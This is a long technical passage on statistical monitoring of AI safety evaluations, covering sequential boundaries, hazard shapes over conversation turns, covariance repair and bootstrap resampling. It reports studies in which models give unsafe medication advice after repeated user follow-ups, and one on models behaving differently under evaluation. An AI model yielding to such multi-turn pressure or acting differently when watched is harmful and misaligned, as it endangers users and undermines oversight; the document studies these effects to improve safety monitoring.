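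Magirr and Jiménez give a clinical example of the same danger in a hypothetical trial of a cancer drug with a delayed benefit. Negative values of Z favour the new drug. Z was only −1.22 after 122 deaths but reached −2.72 after 170, past the critical value of −2.44. They warn that a strict rule for abandoning apparently ineffective drugs could have ended the trial before the benefit emerged.

The company can protect itself by refusing to clear a model until enough cases have reached the exposures that matter, for example until 2,000 accounts have completed five months. Nobody can speed up months of use by real people, but if exposure is measured in turns or steps, every batch can cover the full range. Most conversations finish within hours, and a developer can run simulated conversations of 50 turns on the first day.

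### Which other statistics keep independent increments

An analyst who expects late harm might use a weighted logrank test that gives late events more weight. The test statistic keeps independent increments if the weights stay the same from look to look. One such test, from the Fleming–Harrington family, increases the weight as the share of cases without an event falls. In the four scenarios from Zhao and colleagues, its power stayed between 84% and 89%.

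Weighting can also mislead if the hazards cross. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a drug that was worse than the old one for three months, then caught up by six months and was identical from then on. It never led to better survival. A test that ignored the first three months falsely found it superior 20.4% of the time, against a nominal 2.5%. An evaluation that discards the first few turns could similarly rate a new model as safer when the model only causes harm sooner. A "modestly weighted" test, which limits how much the weights can grow, kept the error rate at 2.5% and had at least 83% power in all four scenarios where the drug worked.

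Some analysts use the largest of several weighted statistics, a method called MaxCombo. This maximum does not have the standard joint distribution, so Zhao and colleagues calculate its boundary from the correlations among the component tests across all looks.

#### Gehan's Wilcoxon test

If harm might appear early, analysts sometimes use Gehan's version of the Wilcoxon test, which weights each event by the number of cases at risk at that exposure. That number changes between looks. Suppose 1,000 accounts join at the start of each month. At the end of the second month, 2,000 accounts have been through a first month of use and 1,000 through a second, so a second-month harm gets half the weight of a first-month one. At the end of the third month, the numbers at risk are 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 for the first, second and third months of use, so the same second-month harm gets two thirds of the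 weight of a first-month one. The later statistic therefore reweights the old data as well as adding new data.

If the hazards are low and equal, the correlation between these two looks is 0.78. The standard formula gives 0.50 when calculated from the variances of the two statistics, or 0.71 when calculated from the number of events. For the ordinary logrank test in the same example, the formula gives the true correlation, 0.71.

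The general formulas in Tsiatis and Davidian show which way the error goes. Let w(u, t) be the proportion of cases at risk at exposure u by the time of a look at t, and λ(u) the common hazard. For an earlier look s and a later look t, leaving out a constant,

Var(s) = ∫ w(u, s)³ λ(u) du

Cov(s, t) = ∫ w(u, s)² w(u, t) λ(u) du

Independent increments would require these to be equal. But more cases reach each exposure as time passes, so w(u, t) is at least as large as w(u, s), and the covariance is larger than independent increments would allow. The true correlation is higher than the one calculated from the variances, and by Slepian's inequality a one-sided boundary is too strict. In Tsiatis and Davidian's simulation, the uncorrected two-sided test rejected a true null hypothesis 4.2% of the time instead of 5%. In this case, losing independent increments reduces power without producing extra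 false alarms.

#### Restricted mean survival time

Another option is to compare the average harm-free time up to some limit, known as the restricted mean survival time. This doesn't assume proportional hazards and is easy to explain, for example as "in their first three months, accounts averaged 2.9 months without harm". At an early look, though, every account may have been in use for less time than the final limit. Tsiatis and Davidian note that analysts then use a shorter limit at the early looks and a longer one later, and that the resulting statistic does not have independent increments.

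The same monthly accounts show why. With a limit of two months, a harm in the first month costs two harm-free months and a harm in the second costs one. If the hazards are low, the estimated average is close to

2 − 2ĥ₁ − ĥ₂

where ĥ₁ and ĥ₂ are the estimated hazards for the two months of use. Each is a pooled rate, so the covariance between its earlier and later versions equals the variance of the later one. If the limit stays at two months, the multipliers 2 and 1 stay the same as well, and the whole estimate inherits this property. If the limit grows to three months, the later estimate becomes

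3 − 3ĥ₁ − 2ĥ₂ − ĥ₃

The multipliers have changed, and the covariance no longer equals the later variance.

| In units of the monthly hazard divided by 1,000 | Limit stays at two months | Limit grows from two months to three |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at the end of month 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Variance at the end of month 3 | 1.83 | 6.00 |
| Covariance between the two looks | 1.83 | 3.00 |

With the growing limit, the variance doubles despite the additional data, because the company is now estimating something harder. Information therefore halves, and the standard formula gives an impossible correlation of 1.41.

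A fixed limit avoids this, but the company can't take its first look until some accounts have reached the limit, and it will miss any harm that occurs after the limit. The wait hardly matters for conversations, because an evaluation that always runs eight turns can use a limit of eight turns from the first look.

### Hazard shapes in language models

Three studies of language models provide evidence on how hazards change over turns or steps. Two of them measure events other than harm.

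In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested whether models stick to a refusal to give medication advice. They wrote 500 scenarios in which a user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks what to take. The user then sends two follow-up prompts that were fixed in advance. Jamil and Schmitt ran eight models on every scenario, producing 4,000 conversations. An automated grader labelled the replies and agreed with two physicians on 94.3% of those in a sample of 400 conversations.

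The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. These figures include conversations that had already gone wrong, so they are not hazards. Jamil and Schmitt also published counts for every sequence of labels, which let us calculate the hazard of a first unsafe reply, meaning the share of conversations with no earlier unsafe reply that produce one at a given turn. Across all models, this hazard was 26.4%, 53.8% and 16.5% at the three turns, so it fell much more steeply at the third turn than the share of unsafe replies did.

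| Model | Hazard, turn 1 | Hazard, turn 2 | Hazard, turn 3 | Unsafe at any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 35.1% | 6.3% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 43.8% | 8.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 88.9% | 65.9% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 67.1% | 36.5% | 90.6% |

The hazards of the two Claude models rise and then fall sharply, but the ratio of Opus's hazard to Sonnet's hardly changes (1.23, 1.25 and 1.35). Two models' hazards can therefore stay roughly proportional even when each varies over turns. The ratio of Llama's hazard to Gemini's, however, falls from 2.1 to 0.75 to 0.55. Llama is more likely than Gemini to give unsafe advice immediately, but less likely to start giving it later.

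For this second pair, the logrank test and the totals give opposite rankings. A logrank test over all three turns, treating the conversations as independent, gives a Z of 3.7 in the direction of Llama being more harmful, because Llama's large excess at the first turn outweighs its later deficits. By the end, though, more of Gemini's conversations had contained unsafe advice. A company comparing such models has to decide in advance whether it cares more about early harm or total harm.

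Two models' hazards can cross even if neither model gets worse relative to the other as a conversation goes on. Suppose half of all scenarios can never produce harm, and in the other half one model has a hazard of 30% per turn and another has 60%. The second model is always twice as risky where harm is possible. But more of its risky scenarios produce harm early, so the scenarios that remain are a safer mix than the first model's. The ratio of its overall hazard to the first model's therefore falls from 2.0 to 1.4 to 0.8 over three turns. This could explain some of the change between Llama and Gemini.

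The hazard also depends on what the user asks. Among conversations that were safe at the first turn, a second-turn question about getting a drug from a pharmacy led to unsafe advice 21.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a question about what other people take. Real users ask different questions in a different order, so the shapes Jamil and Schmitt found may not carry over to a deployed service.

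*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) followed agents for longer, using an adaptation of the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one sweet now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. The event was claiming early, which is a lapse in persistence and not a harm. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, there were three hazard shapes. The hazard was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1, and peaked early then rose again after step 14 for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

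Bogdanov and colleagues did not test for proportional hazards, but a flat hazard and one with an early spike cannot have a constant ratio, so the hazards of models with different shapes are unlikely to be proportional. The flat shape is poorly established for GPT-4o-mini, which had only 15 early claims with a classified reason. Qwen3-235B is also described as nearly flat in one place and as an early-spike model in another. The second rise is the most important finding for monitoring, because an evaluation that stopped after ten steps would have missed it.

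Only Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, formally tested for proportional hazards. After a model answered a question correctly, they challenged it up to eight times with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" The event was the first wrong answer, and they censored conversations without one after eight rounds. The data covered nine models and 36,951 turns.

Their test uses Schoenfeld residuals. At each failure, the analyst takes a feature, such as how much the latest prompt differs from the one before, and compares its value in the conversation that failed with its average across all conversations still at risk. If the feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout, these differences should show no trend over turns. Li and colleagues found a trend for abrupt changes between prompts, with p-values of 0.032 and 0.021 in two versions of their statistical model.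 The evidence was stronger for the terms that let the effects of such changes vary between AI models (p = 0.003). They found no clear trend for prompt length or the total change over the conversation.

The study did not report a separate result for model identity, so it does not establish whether the ratio between any two models stays constant. It does suggest that the ratio depends on how the user's prompts change and when in the conversation they change. The TAF-MED counts remain the most direct evidence of non-proportional harm, but they come from three turns on a single medical topic.

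### One model against a fixed rate

The logrank test gets its expected counts from a comparison model. A company with only a fixed tolerance usually assumes instead that harm occurs at a constant rate, so the expected number of harms is the tolerated rate multiplied by the total exposure.

Suppose the tolerance is 1% of accounts having a first harm within 30 days, and 2,000 accounts joined ten days ago. At a constant rate, a third of the expected 20 harms, or 6.7, should have occurred by now. If all the harm occurs in the first ten days, a model exactly at tolerance will have produced 20 on average. Z is then 5.2, and the company raises a false alarm. If all the harm occurs in the last ten days, the count will be zero and Z will be −2.6, low enough to clear a model at the limit of tolerance under Pocock's boundary. Both errors come from the expected count rather than the correlation between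 looks, so a different boundary would not fix them.

The simplest remedy is to leave accounts out until they have completed 30 days, but this delays every alarm. Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, propose a compromise for clinical trials. A patient counts as a full case if they have had the harmful event or can no longer have it, for example because they died of another cause. A patient who is still being followed counts as the fraction of the window they have completed. The sum is the effective sample size, which replaces the number of conversations in the company's original formula for Z. For an agent, a task that finishes safely would count as a full case, because it can no longer go wrong, and a task that is one third done would count as a third.

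Counting by fractions assumes that events are spread evenly over the window. Martens and colleagues simulated violations of this assumption in groups of 50 or 200 patients, with tolerated rates of 10% or 25%, a 30-day window and a nominal error of 5%. When events clustered early, their method had error rates of 5% to 7%, while rules that assumed a constant rate mostly had higher ones, sometimes above 10%. When events clustered late, the error rates were 2% to 5% for their method and 1% to 4% for the constant-rate rules.

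Those results are probably too favourable for a fast-growing AI service. The simulated trials recruited patients evenly over two years, so by the end only about 4% were still within their 30-day window. The assumption about timing matters much more if most accounts are new. Part of the advantage over constant-rate rules comes from counting a harmed patient as a full case, whereas those rules count only the days before the harm. At a tolerance of 1%, so few accounts are harmed that the two ways of counting would give almost the same expected count.

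Using partial follow-up leads to earlier alarms. With a tolerated rate of 10% and a true rate of at least 25%, Martens and colleagues found that 15% to 22% fewer harmful events occurred under their rules than under rules that waited for a full 100-day window. With a 30-day window, the reduction was 5% to 8%. Pocock's boundary was an exception. It performed poorly in these simulations because testing was so frequent that the boundary used at least half of its permitted error on the first 10% of patients, which left little for the rest of the trial. A company that prefers Pocock's boundary for alarms should therefore use it with a few large batches rather than after every case.

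The method of Martens and colleagues does not strictly require events to be evenly spread over time. A partly followed case counts as a fraction, which should be the share of harms that normally occur by that point. Martens and colleagues approximate it with the share of time elapsed. A company with records from an earlier model could use that model's actual timing instead. If half of its first harms came within five days, a five-day-old account would count as half a case. The expected counts would then be right for a new model with the same timing, but not for one whose harm comes later.

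## Can statistics without independent increments be repaired?

A company that wants to use Gehan's test, or any other statistic with correlated increments, can keep the statistic and calculate the boundary from the true covariances between looks. Alternatively, it can combine the results of successive looks into a new statistic that has independent increments, and then use standard software.

Both repairs start from the covariance matrix V, which has the variance of the statistic at each look on its diagonal and the covariances between looks elsewhere. Suppose a statistic X has variance 1 at the first look and 3 at the second, with covariance 1.5, so that V = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 3]]. If the increments were independent, the covariance would equal the earlier variance, 1. The standard formula therefore gives a correlation of √(1/3), or 0.58, between the two values of Z, but the true correlation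 is 1.5/√3, or 0.87.

### Calculating the boundary from the true covariance

Slud and Wei published the first repair in 1982, for Gehan's test. According to Kim and Tsiatis, they divided the permitted type I error among the looks in advance, giving an amount α_k to look k. For a one-sided alarm, the critical value c_k is then the number for which

P(Z_1 ≤ c_1, …, Z_{k−1} ≤ c_{k−1}, Z_k > c_k) = α_k

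A spending function uses the same condition, but here the probability comes from a joint normal distribution with the true correlations, so a computer has to integrate over all the looks together.

In the two-look case, suppose the company allots a 1.25% false-alarm rate to each look. The first critical value is 2.24 whatever the correlation. The second is 2.05 with the true correlation of 0.87, but the standard formula gives 2.17. Using 2.17 would lower the total false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 2.1%, so the company would unintentionally lose power.

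Kim and Tsiatis criticise Slud and Wei's amounts as arbitrary, and point out that a test can stop just after the evidence has moved the other way. Suppose the company checks ordinary counts against the 1% tolerance after each of two batches of 2,000 conversations, and allots 0.05% to the first look and 2.45% to the second. The critical values are 3.29 and 1.96. A first batch with 34 harmful conversations gives a Z of 3.15, which raises no alarm. The second batch has 19, one fewer than expected, yet the combined Z of 2.07 raises the alarm. This cannot happen with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, which is constant for the score, because a batch with fewer harms than expected lowers the score.

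Lan and DeMets replaced the arbitrary amounts with a spending function a year later. Their function needs an information fraction, but some statistics without independent increments do not gain information steadily. In the earlier restricted mean example with a growing limit, information halved between looks. Fixed amounts per look still work in that case.

Planning is harder because the company needs V before it has any data to calculate how large the evaluation must be. Van Lancker and colleagues note that it is difficult to work out how much larger the maximum sample must be than the sample for a single test. For this purpose, *A Simulation-free Group Sequential Design with Max-combo Tests* (2019) predicts the correlations from assumptions about recruitment and hazards. The correlations can be estimated from the trial's data when the boundary is calculated, but the sample size depends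 on the prediction.

### Combining the looks

The second repair changes the statistic instead of the boundary. At look j, the company has the results X_1 to X_j, and it can add them together with any weights it likes:

Y_j = a_j1 X_1 + a_j2 X_2 + … + a_jj X_j

Tsiatis and Davidian proved which weights give Y independent increments. Choose any list of constants b = (b_1, …, b_K), one per look. Write b_j for the first j of them and V_j for the covariance matrix of the first j results. The weights at look j must be

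a_j = V_j⁻ b_j

where V_j⁻ is the inverse of V_j. Every set of weights of this form gives independent increments, and no other set does. The theorem requires that V can be inverted and that each Y_j gives some weight to the newest result, X_j.

The proof is short if we read the formula backwards. Multiplying both sides by V_j gives V_j a_j = b_j, which means that the covariance of X_i with Y_j is b_i for every i up to j. That covariance is the same at every later look. Now take an earlier look j and a later look k. Since Y_j is a weighted sum of X_1 to X_j,

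Cov(Y_j, Y_k) = a_j1 b_1 + a_j2 b_2 + … + a_jj b_j

The right-hand side does not depend on k, so it equals its value at k = j, which is Var(Y_j). Therefore Cov(Y_j, Y_k) = Var(Y_j), which is the first form of independent increments.

For the converse, suppose Y has independent increments. Then the change from Y_j to Y_k is uncorrelated with Y_1 to Y_j. Because the newest X has nonzero weight in each Y, we can solve for X_1 to X_j from Y_1 to Y_j, so the change is also uncorrelated with X_1 to X_j. Each X_i therefore has the same covariance with every Y from look i onwards. If we call that covariance b_i, we recover the formula.

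#### The two-look case

Take b = (1, 3). At the first look, Y_1 = X_1. At the second, the weights must give Y_2 a covariance of 1 with X_1 and 3 with X_2:

a_21 + 1.5 a_22 = 1

1.5 a_21 + 3 a_22 = 3

The solution is −2 and 2, so Y_2 = 2X_2 − 2X_1. Its variance is 4 × (3 + 1 − 2 × 1.5) = 4, and its covariance with Y_1 is 2 × 1.5 − 2 × 1 = 1, which equals Var(Y_1) as required. The first look now comes at a quarter of the final information, as in Merck's example, so the critical values from that example, 2.955 and 1.978, would also apply here.

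#### Choosing b

Any b keeps the false-alarm rate correct, so the company can choose the one that best detects the harm it suspects. Suppose this harm would give the results means μ_1, μ_2 and so on. The best combination at each look has the largest mean relative to its standard deviation, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its weights are proportional to V_j⁻μ_j. Setting b proportional to μ therefore gives both independent increments and the highest power. In the two-look case, b = (1, 3) suits harm that makes the second result's mean three times the first's.

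The table compares the options when 1.25% of the error goes to each look and the harm makes X average 1.5 at the first look and 4.5 at the second.

| | X with the standard boundary | X with the boundary from its true covariance | Y with the standard boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between looks used for the boundary | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Critical value at look 2 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 2.18 |
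| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of detecting the harm | 67% | 71% | 80% |

If the original statistic is efficient, its mean under the alternative is proportional to its variance, and the formula puts all the weight on the newest result. For example, the formula leaves the pooled count of independent conversations unchanged.

Tsiatis and Davidian estimate μ from both groups pooled, so the weights do not depend on which group is doing worse. A company that chose b after seeing where the harm occurred would lose the guarantee.

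#### The negative weight

In this case, the negative weight on X_1 subtracts early data that the cumulative X_2 already includes, rather than counting early harm as evidence of safety. Y_2 is therefore twice the change since the first look. The change has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with X_1, and its mean under the suspected pattern is 2. A change of 2 predicts an X_1 of 1, which is also the mean of X_1 under that pattern, so X_1 adds no further evidence.

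With other choices of b, early harm really does count against an alarm. If the company expects the harm later and sets b = (0.5, 3), the weights become −4 and 3, and

Y_2 = 3X_2 − 4X_1 = 3(X_2 − X_1) − X_1

with a variance of 7. Suppose X_1 is 2 and X_2 is 4. The original statistic has a Z of 2.31 at the second look, but the new one has a Z of only 1.51, because the early excess lowers it.

The reverse error is worse for an alarm against a fixed tolerance. Suppose a model is safer than the tolerance at first and exactly at the tolerance afterwards, so X_1 averages −2 and the change averages zero. Y_2 then averages +2, and a single test of Y_2 at the 2.5% level would raise an alarm 11% of the time, although the model never exceeded the tolerance. The theorem guarantees the false-alarm rate only if every X averages zero. So before using a one-sided alarm, a company should rewrite each Y in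 terms of X_1 and the later changes, and discard any b that gives one of them a negative weight.

### What the simulation found

Tsiatis and Davidian tested the method on 10,000 simulated trials per scenario, each with 1,000 patients. Patients joined steadily over two units of time, where one unit was the average time to an event in the first group. The five looks were at times 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The tests were two-sided with a total error of 5%, and they could use 5%, 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% of that total by the successive looks.

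In the "constant" scenario, the second group's hazard was 26% higher throughout. In the "fading" scenario, the groups differed most at the start. In the "delayed" scenario, their hazards were equal until time 0.6, and then the second group's was 60% higher.

| Test | False rejections | Power, constant | Power, fading | Power, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehan's Wilcoxon, standard boundary | 4.2% | 81.2% | 79.1% | 27.9% |
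| Gehan's Wilcoxon, boundary from true covariance | 4.9% | 83.0% | 81.3% | 30.1% |
| Gehan's Wilcoxon, combined to target a constant ratio | 5.0% | 85.1% | 80.2% | 55.8% |
| Gehan's Wilcoxon, combined to target a delay | 5.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 81.2% |
| Logrank | 4.9% | 89.3% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| Restricted mean, boundary from true covariance | 4.8% | 88.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| Restricted mean, combined to target a delay | 4.9% | 81.9% | 61.1% | 87.1% |

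The covariances explain why ignoring the failed assumption made the Wilcoxon test too strict. On a scale where the last look has a variance of 1, the first look had a variance of 0.058 and the second 0.240. Independent increments would require a covariance of 0.058 between the two looks, but it was 0.092. The true correlation was therefore 0.78, whereas the standard formula gives 0.49, and underestimating the correlation makes a boundary too strict.

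Correcting the boundary alone added only about two percentage points of power. The large gain under delayed harm, from 30.1% to 81.2%, came from choosing weights that matched that pattern. Independent increments make such a combination easy to monitor but do not account for its power.

A test designed for the wrong pattern can lose a lot of power. The Wilcoxon combination built for a delayed difference detected the fading difference only 61.5% of the time, about 20 points less than the same test with a corrected boundary. The restricted mean lost about 16 points in the same way. In a safety evaluation, an alarm tuned to late harm could therefore miss almost four in ten models whose harm comes early.

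Under delayed harm, the targeted Wilcoxon test had slightly more power than the logrank test but tended to detect harm later, using 4.74 looks on average compared with 4.30. The targeted restricted mean did better on both power and speed, averaging 3.97 looks. A company unsure when harm will appear could reasonably use the logrank test, which needs no repair and had at least 76% power in all three scenarios.

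The combined statistic also uses only one total per look, and the individual harms behind those totals may contain more evidence. In the earlier example, a service gains 1,000 accounts a month and has looks after two and three months. If a new model becomes more harmful than the old one from an account's second month of use, the best combination of the two Gehan totals raises the average Z at the later look by 17% over Gehan's test alone. An ordinary logrank test on the same accounts raises it by 47%, and a logrank test that ignores first-month harms more than doubles it. Both logrank tests already have independent increments. If the company still has the event data, switching to a different statistic may therefore help more than repairing the original, although ignoring the first month can hide early harm.

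### Repairing estimates

Van Lancker and colleagues had already developed a method for the case in which every look estimates the same quantity. At look k, the company takes its latest estimate θ̂_k and subtracts multiples of its differences from the earlier ones:

θ̃_k = θ̂_k − λ_1(θ̂_k − θ̂_1) − … − λ_{k−1}(θ̂_k − θ̂_{k−1})

Each difference averages zero, so adding multiples of the differences doesn't change the quantity being estimated in large samples. The company chooses the multiples that minimize the variance. The earlier mixing argument for efficient estimates then applies to the new estimates, so they also have independent increments.

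The method corrects the earlier example in which a company grades 1,000 conversations, then 4,000, and reports the plain average of the two rates. Suppose it finds 16 harmful conversations in the first batch (1.6%) and 40 in the second (1%). The plain average is 1.3%. The best multiple is −0.6, which gives

θ̃_2 = 1.3% + 0.6 × (1.3% − 1.6%) = 1.12%

That is exactly the pooled rate, 56 out of 5,000. The formula equals 1.6θ̂_2 − 0.6θ̂_1, so the negative weight here removes the excess influence that the plain average gave the small batch.

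In Tsiatis and Davidian's terms, this is the case b = (1, 1, …, 1), because a true effect moves every estimate by the same amount. The variance never increases from one look to the next, so information never falls. The method also lets the company use different estimators at different looks, provided that they estimate the same harm rate and that the company specified the switch in advance. It could start with human labels alone and add an automatic grader's scores once it has enough labels to correct them.

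Van Lancker and colleagues designed the method for estimators that adjust for patients' characteristics, which can lose their independent increments if the adjustment model is wrong. In simulations based on a stroke trial without interim analyses, such an estimator reduced the average sample from 571 patients to 433, while power fell from 88.4% to 87.3%.

How much a wrong model harms a trial is less clear. When they simulated the stroke trial with an interim analysis, the increments were close to independent, and the repair made almost no difference. They then built two cases to violate the assumption, using wrong models that changed between looks, and simulated 100,000 trials of each. The type I error rose from the intended 5% to 5.37% and 5.51%. In these cases the later estimate was positively correlated with its change since the first look, so the correlations between looks were lower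 than the standard formula assumes and the boundary was too lax. The repair reduced the rates to 5.07% and 5.31%. They attribute the remaining excess in the second case to sample size.

These errors are small compared with those from a wrong variance, which more than doubled some error rates in the earlier examples. Van Lancker and colleagues acknowledge that they have no example of a large inflation. They recommend the repair as a precaution because nobody can know in advance how large the inflation will be in a particular case.

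### Estimating the covariances in an AI evaluation

Either repair needs V, and an AI developer will usually have to estimate it. The most general method is the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. Suppose the same users appear in several batches. At each look, the company would:

1. draw users at random with replacement until it has as many as in the original data, keeping each user's whole history;
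2. recalculate the statistic for every look so far from the users drawn, using only the data that had arrived by that look;
3. repeat this a few thousand times and take the covariances of the results across repetitions.

Step 1 must use the same draw of users for all looks, because drawing a new set for each look would give near-zero covariances between looks.

The company must also be able to reconstruct the data it had at each look. Tsiatis and Davidian warn trial analysts to keep the data from earlier analyses for this reason. For an AI evaluation, that means saving each conversation's labels as they stood at each look, along with the prompts, the model version and the grader version. If the company regrades old conversations and overwrites the labels, it can no longer calculate the covariance between the results it actually used.

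#### What to resample

The units that the company draws must be independent of one another. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) call this the key assumption in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists. Results within a unit can be related in any way, but the analyst has to know which results belong to which unit. If the company reuses prompts, it should draw whole prompts with all their replies, or whole families of prompts if some are paraphrases of others. *evalci*, a Python library for comparing models, resamples this way when it calculates an interval, according to its 2026 documentation paper.

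Treating the wrong unit as independent usually makes the estimated variance too small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared models' research proposals in 1,200 pairs, with six pairs for each of 200 sets of background literature. Drawing whole sets instead of single pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, which means the variances were 1.2 to 1.6 times as large. The ranking of the models did not change. The risk is greater with large units. By the design-effect formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.01 among one customer's 1,000 conversations makes the variance of their total about 11 times what it would be if the conversations were independent.

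An automatic grader that scores several conversations in one session can make those scores correlated. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three commercial models accept or reject 30 research proposals, presenting all 30 together in a shuffled order and repeating this 200 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection but 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. All three models were also stricter in some sessions than in others. Li and Ding therefore resample whole sessions. A company whose grader scores many conversations in one prompt should also resample whole sessions, or have the grader score each conversation separately. If one user's conversations are spread over several sessions, neither users nor sessions are independent, and resampling only users or only sessions will miss part of the correlation.

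A company can also draw users and then draw from each selected user's conversations. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this two-stage version as more conservative than keeping every text from each person drawn. For V, keeping each user's whole history is simpler because it preserves the links between that user's results at different looks.

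#### Too few units or too few harms

The number of independent units limits how well the company can estimate V, however many replies each unit contains. With 20 equally informative units, the estimated variance is typically wrong by about 30%, and with 200 by about 10%. The estimate is less precise when harm is rare. If a batch of 2,000 users contains 20 harmful conversations, each from a different user, the variance estimate depends almost entirely on those 20 and is typically wrong by about 22%.

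*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used 22 tasks as its units. The usual clustered formula gave a p-value of 0.0002. A wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps all the units and randomly flips the sign of each one's errors, gave 0.0018. The bootstrap p-value was about nine times as large, but the conclusion did not change.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 prompts with 84 replies each. For refusals, which were common enough to analyse, resampling whole prompts raised the p-value only from 0.050 to 0.062. For harmful compliance, the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18, because some resamples had so little variation in harmful replies that their standard errors became unstable. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result, noting that the estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. Twenty prompts would not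 be enough for an evaluator to decide whether to raise an alarm.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for most linear regressions, but resampling whole clusters works with a wider range of models. Neither method makes up for having too few independent prompts, so writing 200 more prompts would help much more than collecting another 84 replies to each of the first 20.

### Errors that remain after the repair

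When two looks are close together, V is nearly singular, so small errors in estimating it change the weights a lot. Suppose the second look adds only 10% to the information, the true variances are 1 and 1.1, and the true covariance is 1. This statistic already has independent increments, and with b = (1, 1.1) the correct weights at the second look are 0 and 1. If the company estimates the covariance as 1.03, the weights become −0.84 and 1.79. The combined statistic then varies more than the company thinks, and a single test at the 2.5% level has an error rate of 3.0%. An estimate of 1.05 would imply a correlation above 1, and the method would fail. The company can avoid this problem by leaving out looks that add little information. Calculating the boundary from the true covariance is less sensitive to such errors, because it does not use the inverse of V to choose weights.

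Van Lancker and colleagues' method cannot remove a bias that is the same at every look, because its weights always sum to one (1.6 − 0.6 in the example). If a grader adds 0.1 percentage points to every estimate, the repaired estimate is also 0.1 points too high. Resampling does not reveal the bias, because every draw contains it. Li and Ding show that the way a company averages ratings can introduce such a bias. When one rating affects the next, comparing the plain average ratings of two groups of items can misstate the difference in their quality, even if the grader sees the items in random order, and more ratings make the wrong answer look more certain. They correct this by modeling how the grader's ratings depend on one another, which has to be done before either repair.

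Using a single baseline sample causes a related problem, because drawing new users doesn't change the baseline's sampling error. If the company knows the variance of that error, it can add the variance to every entry of the covariance matrix of the estimates.

Both repairs also need the null hypothesis to stay the same at every look. The test can use the restricted mean with a growing limit, because two models with equal hazards have equal means at every limit, so every X averages zero. But the estimates at different limits measure different quantities, so Van Lancker and colleagues' method does not apply to them. If an update changes the model's harm rate between looks, the company can still calculate V and a set of weights, but the result will mix the old model's harm with the new one's, and negative weights could subtract one from the other.

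## Can the assumption be avoided altogether?

A company that cannot work out how its looks are correlated can still control its false-alarm rate. It can divide the permitted error among the looks, which is safe under any correlation, or it can monitor with an e-process, which doesn't use the joint distribution of the looks. Both methods lose some power. The e-process also replaces the independent-increments assumption with a different one, which reused prompts or a biased grader can violate.

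### Dividing the error among the looks

The Bonferroni correction relies on the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With five looks and a total error of 2.5%, the company tests at the 0.5% level each time, so the critical value is 2.58 instead of Pocock's 2.41. The total error cannot exceed 2.5%, however the looks are correlated.

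With five looks, a Bonferroni plan loses only a modest amount of efficiency. If the increments are in fact independent, the company's overall false-alarm probability is only about 1.6%, below the 2.5% it allows. Where a single test would need 10,000 conversations for 90% power, a Pocock plan needs up to 12,100 and a Bonferroni plan up to about 13,200. In the running example, the Z of 2.59 at look 3 just passes the Bonferroni threshold, so the alarm comes at the same look as under Pocock.

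The gap widens with more looks. For 20 looks, the critical values are 3.02 and 2.67. The company can allow for an unlimited number of looks by giving look k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total error, since these shares add to one. But the critical value then rises with every look, reaching about 4.3 by the 52nd weekly look.

Bonferroni also works for statistics that lack independent increments, such as Gehan's test, and requires only the variance at each look. In the two-look example from the previous section, the second critical value would be 2.24 instead of the 2.05 from the true covariance, and the chance of detecting the harm would fall from 71% to 64%. For rare harms, the company can use exact tests with Bonferroni. At a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 conversations per batch, the alarm counts would be 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, compared with 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11 for the exact boundary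 that assumes independent batches.

The guarantee holds only if each test is valid. If the company underestimates the variance, or uses a grader that flags too many harmless conversations, each test has an error rate above 0.5% and the rates sum to more than 2.5%.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-process measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen, 2026) explains it for a trial that compares a single success rate with a fixed limit. The company's test of a 1% harm rate has the same form.

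The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each conversation, they stake some fraction of it on the reply being harmful. A winning stake pays out 100 times over, which is a fair price if the harm rate is 1% and a bad one if the rate is lower. If the company suspects a rate of 1.5%, the fraction that makes the money grow fastest is 0.505%. A harmful conversation then multiplies the money by 1.5, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.985/0.99, or about 0.995. After n conversations, of which X were harmful, the gambler has

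M = (0.015 / 0.01)^X × (0.985 / 0.99)^(n − X)

This is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data at a rate of 1.5% divided by their probability at 1%.

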